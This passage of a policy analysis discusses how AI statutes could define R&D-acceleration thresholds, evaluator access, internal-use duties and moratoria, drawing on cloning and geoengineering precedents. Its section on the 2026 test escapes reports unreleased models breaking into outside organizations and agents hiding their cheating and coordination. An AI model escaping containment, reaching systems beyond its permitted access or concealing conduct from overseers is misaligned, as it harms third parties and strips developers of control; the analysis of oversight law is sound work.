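The last two statements, made a day apart, are consistent because one concerns a released model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. A statute that applied to "a model that doubles the pace of AI research" would not have covered Mythos 5.2, but one that applied to "a developer whose research has doubled in pace, or is expected to" would have covered Anthropic from November 10 at the latest.

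Investors got the news through a filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The company had good reason to be careful with investors, because American securities law makes it liable for a misleading prospectus. A safety statute needs a comparable duty to tell a regulator promptly when a system crosses a capability threshold. Otherwise, whether the public finds out will depend on whether the company happens to be selling shares.

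### METR's assessment

METR had meanwhile been examining the same question from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half people there from August 12 to October 29. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

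The main estimate was that Anthropic's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that share applies to the main estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's policy requires only a substantial contribution from AI, so this could be enough to trigger it, but a statute that required AI alone to double the pace would not have applied.

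Informed people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the company had already met the threshold by July 15. METR calculated from the private report that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. METR's Ajeya Cotra, judging from the later assessment, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

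In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI agents caused the acceleration in late 2025. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, the blogger argues, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning, and nobody then credited AI agents with the change. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, perhaps because the same method reached Anthropic later. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks that AI explains most of the current pace. The public curve cannot show which cause was responsible, because either would make it steeper.

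Most of the evidence that might settle the question is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. The forecasts matter most because Anthropic based its determination partly on what it expected from future models.

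### Forecast or observation

Anthropic had good reason to include expectations in its threshold, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. If a law takes effect only once a doubling is proven, the regulator could be a generation of models behind.

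Forecasts are much harder to contest, though. An outsider can recalculate a growth rate from past scores, as METR did, but can do little to check an undisclosed prediction about an unnamed model. A trigger based on what a developer "expects" also gives the developer a reason not to make forecasts or not to write them down.

The drafter can reduce both problems by attaching different duties to each kind of evidence. If a crossing is expected, the company would have to notify the regulator, preserve its data and admit evaluators, which would be a small burden if the forecast turned out wrong. If a crossing is observed, heavier duties would apply, such as obtaining a license. The statute should also require every covered company to file a quarterly forecast, stating its method and the expected date, so that the regulator can compare the forecast with what happened and stop trusting a company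 that always fails to predict its crossings.

### Who has to prove it

If a statute applied once a developer's pace of progress had doubled, whether it applied could depend on who had the burden of proof, even if everyone accepted METR's estimate of 1.9 and its range from 1.5 to 2.8.

| Rule in the statute | Does the duty begin? |
|---|---|
| The regulator must show with high confidence that the pace has doubled | No, because the range starts at 1.5 |
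| The more likely answer decides | No, but only just |
| The developer must show with high confidence that the pace has not doubled | Yes, because the range extends to 2.8 |

An earlier METR review shows the same thing with weaker evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed in its May 2026 review, but relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found Anthropic's own case inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. If Anthropic had borne the burden of proof with only that report as evidence, it should have lost, even though its conclusion was probably correct.

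The developer should usually carry the burden of proof, since it has the model, the data and the staff. Europe's presumption works this way, though it allows an exception. Where a criminal conviction is at stake, the government should carry the burden instead. A legislature that wants both can require developers to test or seek permission when a system's capabilities are uncertain, and reserve prison for people who ignore that requirement.

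### Access for outside evaluators

Meeting a burden of proof, or checking that someone else has met it, requires access to the evidence. METR has had unusually good access to AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) covers its first risk report, for which it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams, but this access, like METR's, depends on company consent.

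The autumn assessment shows the limits of an evaluation that depends on the company's consent. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR was in a weak position and was honest about it. It took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

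A statute can put evaluators in a stronger position. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A drafter following that approach should extend it to unreleased models and to records of how the company uses AI in research, because evaluating any single model may not reveal a doubling in the pace of research. The regulator should also receive the full report, even if the public receives a redacted one. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a fair reason to withhold details from the public, but not from the official who has to decide. Mowshowitz goes further and urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment.

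### When the test is inconclusive

Many capability tests will end without a clear answer. If a statute provides only for "crossed" and "not crossed", an unclear result will in practice count as "not crossed", which rewards developers for testing badly. An interim duty would avoid this by requiring the developer to apply the safeguards for a crossing while the result is unclear, and to repeat the test by a set date with a larger budget. Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out the need for them.

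This rule will sometimes burden a harmless model. Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept a similar drawback in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* When classifying research for a limit on computing, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. Their reasoning applies better to a dangerous ability that would be hard to contain than to a modest one, where the harm a delay did to patients or businesses might exceed the harm it prevented.

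Interim duties should also have a time limit, or an agency could keep a product off the market for years by never finishing its tests. After a second unclear result, a named official should have perhaps 60 days to make a finding and publish the reasons. American nuclear law once had a similar requirement: a formal finding of "practical value" before commercial licenses could be issued. If the official misses the deadline, the safeguards should lapse if the agency caused the delay, but stay in force if the developer caused it by withholding data or refusing to pay for an adequate test.

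## Choosing the stage at which duties begin

A capability test protects people only if the developer has to run it early enough. Duties can begin when scientists start their research, when a company trains a model, when its own staff use the model, when the company releases it, or when the model does harm. An earlier start gives a regulator more time to prevent harm but burdens more people whose work would never cause harm.

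### What each stage catches

| Duties begin at | What the law can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A dangerous method before anyone has used it | Scientists need permission for work that mostly leads to nothing dangerous |
| Training | A model before it has learned to do harm | Officials must judge a model they cannot yet test |
| Internal use | Escapes, sabotage, and AI that builds better AI | Inspectors need access to a company's private work |
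| Release | Harm to customers, and misuse by them | The company may have used the model for months already, and nobody can recall published weights |
| Harm | Any damage a victim can prove, even if no legislator foresaw it | The damage has already happened |

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that American drug companies must send regulators their trial plans before they test a drug, and that inspectors work on site at nuclear plants. AI laws mostly start to apply at release, partly because release is easy to see. Whatever the developer discloses, customers complain about a released model, researchers probe it and competitors study it. Internal use produces none of these signals, so a regulator may not know that a model exists.

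The internal version of a model can also be more dangerous than the public one. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give their researchers versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

Even release is harder to define than it sounds. Scientists often publish their models and code alongside their papers, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that this could make them liable under the EU's AI Act, even if they sell nothing.

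### The United Nations cloning talks

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against human reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. All 191 member states agreed that it should be banned, according to the Progress Educational Trust, but the talks ended without a treaty because states could not agree on the stage of cloning at which the ban should begin.

Cloning for research and cloning to produce a child both begin with a cloned embryo. Costa Rica, with American support, proposed banning the creation of cloned embryos for either purpose. Belgium's draft banned only reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate cloning for research, according to a United Nations press release.

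Supporters of the total ban argued that once laboratories held stocks of cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop a doctor from implanting one. Many of them also regarded the embryo as a human life, and objected that a treaty that let scientists create it but forbade anyone to implant it would in effect require its destruction. Supporters of Belgium's position wanted to protect research that might treat disease. The delegate from Cyprus added that states already agreed about cloning babies but could argue about that research for many years.

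On November 6, 2003, Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, asked the General Assembly's legal committee to postpone the question for two years. The motion, which Belgium supported, passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The total-ban bloc wanted to press on despite its thin majority. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, it expected more states to join once serious negotiations began and feared that scientists would start cloning embryos in the meantime. In December, the General Assembly agreed to a one-year delay.

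The same two camps returned in October 2004. Belgium's new text moved a little toward its opponents' position by requiring states to control, but not ban, other forms of cloning. On November 19 the committee avoided another close vote by dropping both plans for a treaty and taking up an Italian proposal for a non-binding declaration.

The committee approved the declaration in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The full General Assembly adopted it on March 8 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (Arsanjani, *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2006). Fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. Of the two countries that had started the process, Germany voted in favor and France against, according to C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations*.

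The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that considers embryo research compatible with both can therefore permit it and still say that it follows the text. Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reported opponents' argument that such a divided vote left the declaration without political weight. The bloc that wanted a total ban got wording it liked, but no state took on a legal obligation, even on the one point that all of them accepted.

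### The Council of Europe's protocol

A smaller group of states had already agreed on a binding ban. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a protocol on human cloning for signature in January 1998, less than a year after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The protocol came into force in March 2001. Article 1 prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead.

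The Council of Europe's 1998 protocol on human cloning avoids the argument over stages by leaving each state to define "human being" in its own law. A state that regards an embryo as a human being must ban the creation of cloned embryos, while another state need only ban the birth of a cloned child. The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean someone who has been born.

This kind of agreement has limits. The protocol prohibits different acts in different countries, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Britain, which licensed embryo research, and Germany, which banned it, both stayed out. Belgium later proposed much the same bargain at the United Nations but failed because its opponents had enough votes to hold out for more. Governments that fear the same AI system could split similarly, with some wanting to ban its training and others only its release. A drafter who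 expects that split could put the agreed stage in the main text and the disputed one in an optional annex.

### Where the EU's AI Act begins

The AI Act grew out of product safety law, in which duties normally begin when a product reaches the market. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and used only for scientific research.

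The Act does not state clearly whether a company's own use of a model counts, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats this as an open question. The best argument that it does count has three steps:

1. A company puts a system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union.
2. To do useful work inside a company, a model usually needs tools, permissions and other software around it, which make it part of a system.
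3. Recital 97 provides that when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

The same recital weakens the argument, because it excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly treats internal processes as covered when they are essential to providing such a product or service or affect the rights of people in the Union. A company that uses a model to sort its own invoices is therefore probably exempt, while one that uses a model to write the code its customers run is probably covered.

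A developer might also argue that a model working on AI research is exempt because it serves only science. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow and compares it with the EU's law on chemicals. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it treats work on scaling up production as product research. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the failure, but not a model that makes the next product cheaper to train. The comparison is only a guide, because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and researchers often cannot know whether a discovery will end up in a product.

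Once the Act covers one of the most capable models, the developer must have managed the model's risks throughout its life, including during development. A company that plans to sell a model therefore has good reason to take care while training it. But if the company never sells the model, and internal use does not bring it under the Act, the duty never applies.

### The test escapes of 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised this question in practice, because both happened during testing. Unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, and on July 31 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that officials had learned of the OpenAI escape "from a corporate blog".

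The Commission's AI Office asked the two companies for information about the incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that breaks the Act faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

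Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks that saying a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test stretches the words. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it once an escaped model affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

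The comparison creates a difficulty because the Commission would want to punish the company for failing to contain the model, but if the Act applies only after an escape, the company had no duty under it to contain the model beforehand. Stanciuc reports that a case could also allege that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. That case would be stronger if the same models later went on sale, because the developer's duties would then extend back over their development. The companies may also argue that both escapes happened before August 2, 2026, when the Commission's power to fine them began.

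Scannell also says that the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. That may help the Commission more than the companies. British judges extended the 1990 embryo law to the cloning method used to create Dolly the sheep, partly because they believed Parliament had not known of it, and EU courts also read laws in light of their purpose. But the EU's legislators considered testing in general and exempted it. The Commission's case therefore looks weakest if the escaped models were only being tested, and strongest if staff were already using them for daily work.

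The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, responded that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its reading as soon as possible, and thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption is that broad.

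General law can apply in the meantime, because most of it has no exemption for tests. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A court can decide such a case without considering whether the developer had released the model, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Internal use under SB 53

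California's SB 53 directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it handles catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

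New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions and adds a registration duty. A large developer must file a statement with the state before it develops or operates a frontier model there, and must renew the statement every two years. The statement identifies the developer but not its unreleased models.

Neither statute defines "extensively". A company might apply the term once twenty researchers use a model all day, or only once the whole staff has it. Kwon and Casper also point out that the states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and that a company can change a model substantially between reports. If engineers retrain a model slightly every day in February and connect it to new tools, it may be far more capable by March, even though no single change met the company's own criteria for disclosure.

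An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments to SB 53 removed internal risk assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. The secrecy is defensible, but it weakens SB 53 by leaving state staff as the only people outside the developers who can check the assessments.

Incident reporting has a larger gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Goodwin (2025). A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, as Axios reported, yet California said the Hugging Face incident fell short of the law's threshold. An agent can therefore break out of one company's systems and into another's without the state having a right to be told.

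### A model that nobody sells

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue and offices in California, New York and Ireland trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations from January to June 2027. For the next year, its researchers use the model to design and train a successor. They then retire the first model without ever selling it, and the successor goes on sale in July 2028.

| Stage | California and New York | European Union |
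|---|---|---|
| January 2027: training begins | The company's safety framework applies; New York must already have its registration | Probably exempt as development |
| July 2027: staff begin using the model | The company reviews its risk assessment, if the use is "extensive" | Disputed |
| July 2027 to June 2028: the model helps build its successor | About four confidential summaries go to California and four to New York | If the Act applies, the company must assess and reduce the risks; if not, it has no duties |
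| If the model escapes during that year | The company reports a qualifying incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | The Commission would apply the Act if the escape affected the EU market; some lawyers disagree |
| July 2028: the successor goes on sale | The company publishes a report on the successor, but none on the original model | Full duties for the successor |

The European dispute would probably be about whether building the successor is "essential" for providing a product. The Commission could argue that the successor is itself the product. The company could reply that its engineers would have built the successor without the model, only more slowly. The company could also deny its Irish staff access to the model, which would weaken the claim that it used the model in the Union.

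These provisions give the American states information but no power to stop the work. The first summaries might arrive in October 2027, three months after the model began working on its successor. If AI had doubled the pace of research, those three months would contain six months of progress at the old rate. Many of the duties Illinois imposes begin only in 2028, halfway through the year of internal use.

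The company might have no clear duties if its training run were slightly smaller. If it had used 9 × 10^25 operations, the model would fall below the threshold in California and New York, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models do, and neither state would receive a summary of the model's risks. The model would still exceed the lower European threshold, but the dispute over internal use would remain.

S. 2938, the Senate bill on federal testing, would not close this gap either. Its ban applies only to deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and weights, but the department would first have to know about the model.

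A full year of secret use would be unusual today. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and METR found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to figures Pistillo cites. But the better a model is at AI research, the more a company gains by keeping it from competitors.

A drafter could close most of the gap by starting the duty when anyone, including the developer's own staff, first uses a model for work other than testing it. The company would notify the regulator before that day instead of summarizing the risks up to three months later. Stronger measures, such as a waiting period before a model may help build the next one, could start on the same date. The duty would need a limit so that it doesn't cover every small model an engineer tries out on a spreadsheet. It could apply only to models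 that score close to the company's best on tests of AI research, regardless of how much computing went into them. Containment during testing would need a separate rule that applies from the first day of training, because both of the summer's escapes happened before this duty would have started.

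## Writing a moratorium and the condition that ends it

At any of these stages, a law can go further than requiring reports or licenses and temporarily forbid the work. A moratorium is a ban meant to last until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. It appeals to legislators who distrust a technology but do not want to permanently decide its future. The drafter has to choose what to forbid, which research to exempt, what ends the ban, and who certifies that it has ended.

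Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, has already tested all four choices. Some methods remove carbon dioxide from the air, for instance by feeding iron to plankton. Others reflect sunlight into space, for instance by spraying fine droplets into the upper atmosphere, and could cool the Earth within about a year. Governments began writing moratoria in 2008, and nobody has used either kind on a scale that would change the global climate.

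Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, counted eighteen proposals for a climate engineering moratorium and found that most did not explain what good it would do. From twelve past moratoria, on subjects from whaling to human cloning, they drew three purposes: managing a risk, taking a stand in a conflict of principle, and helping negotiators reach a deal. The purpose should determine when a moratorium ends. One meant to manage a risk should end with a finding about that risk, and one meant to help negotiators should end when the parties sign a deal, but people who object on principle may not want a moratorium to end.

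### The 2010 decision on geoengineering

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every state except the United States has joined, adopted decision X/33. In paragraph 8(w), reproduced in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, they asked governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until certain conditions are met.

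A footnote defines the scope as any technology that deliberately reduces the sunlight reaching the Earth, or increases the carbon taken out of the atmosphere, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. Read literally, this includes planting a very large forest. The drafters meant the definition to serve only until someone produced a more precise one.

The paragraph exempts small-scale research "in a controlled setting" if the researchers need specific data and have thoroughly assessed the environmental effects beforehand. It does not define "small". ETC Group (2010), a campaign group, wrote that this exception would allow computer modeling, which implies that the ban would otherwise cover it. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), read the ban more narrowly and concluded that it generally does not cover the smallest experiments, because it applies only to work that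 can affect biodiversity.

The ending condition is less clear. Governments are to refrain until there is "an adequate scientific basis" and "appropriate consideration" of the risks to the environment and society. But the paragraph also begins with a reference to the absence of "science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms". ETC Group treats that absence as a further condition, so that the ban would last until both the science and the regulation were in place. One could also read the ban as a temporary substitute for regulation, which would end as soon as a proper regulator existed, whatever the state of the science.

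No one is responsible for deciding whether the conditions have been satisfied. The parties act by consensus, so a single government could block a finding that they have. A government that wanted to go ahead could also declare them satisfied by itself, and the text gives no one the authority to contradict it.

None of this is binding. Paragraph 8 only "invites" governments to "consider the guidance", according to their national circumstances, and a meeting of the parties cannot create a new treaty duty with that wording. Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* points out that people still often describe the decision as a moratorium on geoengineering in general. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024) uses a stronger verb and "urges" the parties to ensure that the 2010 paragraph is implemented, but it does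 not oblige them to do so. Monitoring has also been limited. When the convention's secretariat asked governments what they had done about the paragraph, very few replied, according to a 2016 decision on InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties.

### Iron in the Pacific

In 2008 the same parties had already made a separate rule for ocean fertilization, asking governments to prevent it until there was adequate science and a global regulator. They exempted only small-scale studies "within coastal waters" (quoted in ETC Group, 2024) and did not want anyone to use those studies to sell carbon offsets.

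In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation put about 100 tonnes of iron sulfate into the Pacific, about 300 kilometers west of the Haida Gwaii islands off western Canada. The Haida village of Old Massett had paid for the work, hoping to bring back its salmon, which depend on a food chain that starts with plankton. The company also hoped to sell carbon credits. The release fell outside the 2008 exemption on any reading, yet most of the world learned of it from a newspaper three months later.

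The rules were clear enough for everyone to see that the company had ignored them, but they gave nobody the power to act. Canada was a party to the convention, but the company was not. Canadian officers searched the company's offices in March 2013 under Canadian law on dumping at sea, and no prosecution seems to have followed. Dumping law did not suit the case well because it is aimed at people who want to get rid of something. The international rules treat putting matter into the sea for another purpose as "placement", which is lawful unless it is contrary to the treaty's aims.

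### The London Protocol amendment

States tried to close that gap in October 2013, when the parties to the London Protocol, a 1996 treaty that restricts dumping at sea, adopted an amendment. It would forbid them to allow material to be placed in the sea for any marine geoengineering activity listed in a new Annex 4, unless the annex provides for a permit. The annex has one entry so far, ocean fertilization, which it defines as any activity whose "principal intention" is to stimulate the growth of plankton and other organisms at the base of the food chain. The definition leaves out ordinary fish farming and artificial reefs, but it would have covered the Canadian release, because the company could help the salmon only by growing plankton first.

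A state may issue a permit only for legitimate scientific research. Under an assessment framework that the parties had agreed in 2010, officials proceed roughly as follows:

1. They check that the project asks a real scientific question, has been through peer review, and will not make money directly from the experiment.
2. They assess the site, the material and the likely effects on marine life.
3. They consult other countries that the experiment could affect.
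4. They grant a permit only if the researchers will keep pollution to a minimum, and attach conditions on monitoring.

The framework has no minimum size, so even a tiny experiment has to go through the first check. This is slower than exempting "small" studies, but it leaves less to argue about because an official has to answer each question before anyone sails. The amendment has no ending condition, so fertilization for any purpose other than research stays banned until the parties change the list.

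The amendment would bind the states that accept it, but it will not enter into force until two-thirds of the protocol's parties, at least 36 states, have done so. By 2024 six had accepted it: Britain, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. At that rate the other 30 acceptances would take about 55 more years. Canada was not among the six, so a repeat of the 2012 release would face the same non-binding rules.

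### Exempting research by size or by purpose

An exemption based on purpose gives people a reason to describe their work as research. The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling did not affect permits for scientific whaling, and Japan killed thousands of whales under them. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program was not for purposes of scientific research.

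In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and officials, proposed a moratorium on any attempt to reflect sunlight that was large enough to risk significant harm across borders, whatever its purpose. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023), by an adviser to the commission's secretariat, explains that nobody could escape this ban by calling a large intervention an experiment. Every outdoor experiment then under discussion was many orders of magnitude below that threshold. One that drew wide criticism would have released about a kilogram of sulfur from a balloon.

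A high threshold may prevent researchers from learning the most important things before it is met. A United Nations brief (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because finding out the risks may require outdoor tests, and large tests could cause some of the harm. A moratorium will not end if lifting it requires adequate science but it forbids the experiments needed to produce that science. The drafter can ease this problem by letting tests grow in steps, each depending on the results of the last.

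Three American states have banned geoengineering without setting a condition that would end the ban, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Tennessee's act forbids anyone to release a substance or apparatus into the air within the state with the "express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Florida and Louisiana use nearly the same words and add climate to the list. All three bans depend on the purpose of the release, and none exempts research or sets a minimum size.

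| State | Penalty | How the state finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | None specific to the ban, which is part of the state's air pollution law | No special procedure |
| Florida | Up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000; a lower maximum fine, $5,000, for pilots | Members of the public can file reports, and airports must report aircraft fitted for such work |
| Louisiana | None specific to the ban | The environment department records reports from the public |

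The statutes are both too broad and easy to avoid. A farmer who hires a plane to seed clouds for rain would commit a felony in Florida, though the effect might last only an afternoon. But a scientist who released a kilogram of sulfur only to measure how it spreads could argue that the purpose was not to change the sunlight. In July 2025 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote to airports reminding them of their reporting duty. Nobody seems to have been prosecuted under any of the three laws by late 2026, which is unsurprising because almost nobody in those states was doing what the laws forbid.

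### The data center moratorium

On March 25, 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers on the day it became law, including at sites already partly built. The bill covers facilities used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers any facility, whatever its use, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling. A large supercomputer for weather forecasting could meet that second test, and the bill has no exemption for research.

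The ban would restrict buildings and hardware but not the training of models, so developers could keep using the chips they had. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, after two years the same chips could do work that would take 36 times as much computing with today's methods. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits to builders who broke the rule, but the bill sets no fine or prison term.

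The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that "ensure" a list of results and one of those laws expressly ended it.

| What the later laws must ensure | Could anyone tell whether they had? |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten rights, families or "the future of humanity" | Partly. A system of approval either exists or does not, but no one can show that it ensures humanity's future. The clause also says nothing of models used only inside a company |
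| Workers share in the economic gains, through policies to prevent job losses from AI and to share the companies' wealth with the public | Hardly. The bill names no amount of wealth and no acceptable number of lost jobs |
| New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills | With difficulty, because bills rise for many reasons and an economist would have to estimate what they would have been otherwise |
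| New data centers do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Read strictly, no large building could pass |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a data center | Yes, once Congress decides which communities are affected |
| New data centers receive no government subsidy | Yes, apart from disputes over what counts as a subsidy |
| New data centers create union jobs with strong labor standards | Mostly, since the bill gives examples such as prevailing wages |

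The bill requires the Energy Secretary to report every quarter on each data center's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, among other things. Those reports would help with several of the later rows, but they would not cover the safety of AI products, jobs lost in the wider economy, or consumers' bills.

These problems matter less than they seem to, because the final requirement is an express sentence ending the moratorium. Without that sentence, the moratorium would stay in force even if the later law met every item in the table. A law that included it would almost certainly end the moratorium even if it met only half the items, since one Congress cannot bind the next and courts give effect to the later statute. The list is therefore legally an agenda, and the express sentence is the ending condition. Congress certifies that the condition has been met, and everybody would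 know when it had done so. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, further suggests that the list is an agenda, stating that the later legislation must include these things "but is not limited to" them.

The drawback is that the ban would continue whenever Congress was deadlocked. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators who supported the moratorium could block its repeal as long as they voted together, and a president could veto the repeal. That may suit the sponsor, who would have what Herzog and Parson call a bargaining moratorium, because technology companies that wanted to build would have to help pass the laws on the list.

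The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. The United States would not have such laws itself when the ban began, so officials would have to compare foreign laws with ones Congress had not written. The export ban is in a separate section with no ending condition, so it would remain in place after the construction moratorium ended.

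### The superintelligence statement

The bill quotes a different ending condition in its findings. It comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The 30-word statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.

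These conditions address the fear of losing control of AI more directly than the data center bill's conditions, such as prevailing wages, do. But the statement names nobody to certify that either condition has been met, which is acceptable in a public appeal but would be a serious fault in a statute. If nine in ten computer scientists thought a plan was safe, but the one who disagreed had built the most advanced systems, it would be unclear whether there was a consensus. An opinion poll might find strong public support in March and weak support in June, after an accident or just a change in the question.

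The scientific condition also has the problem that the United Nations brief described for geoengineering. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence will be safe before anyone had built one to examine. They might do this by testing a method of control on weaker systems and working out whether it should still work on stronger ones. The law would then have to permit the weaker systems, and the drafter would have to define how they differ from the forbidden ones.

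A legislature could turn both conditions into procedures. It might ask the national science academies of several countries to judge a specific plan, and treat agreement by three-quarters of them as consensus. To test public support, it could hold a referendum or require a legislative vote after the next general election. Opponents would complain that the academies were the wrong experts or that the referendum question was slanted, and they might be right, but the procedures would still determine whether the conditions had been met.

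### When nobody can certify the end

If nobody can certify that the condition for ending a moratorium has been met, officials who need that finding to lift an enforced ban will leave it in place, because lifting it exposes them to blame and waiting does not. But if the ban has no force, or someone is strong enough to defy it, those who want to proceed and can do so will announce that the condition has been met or simply go ahead.

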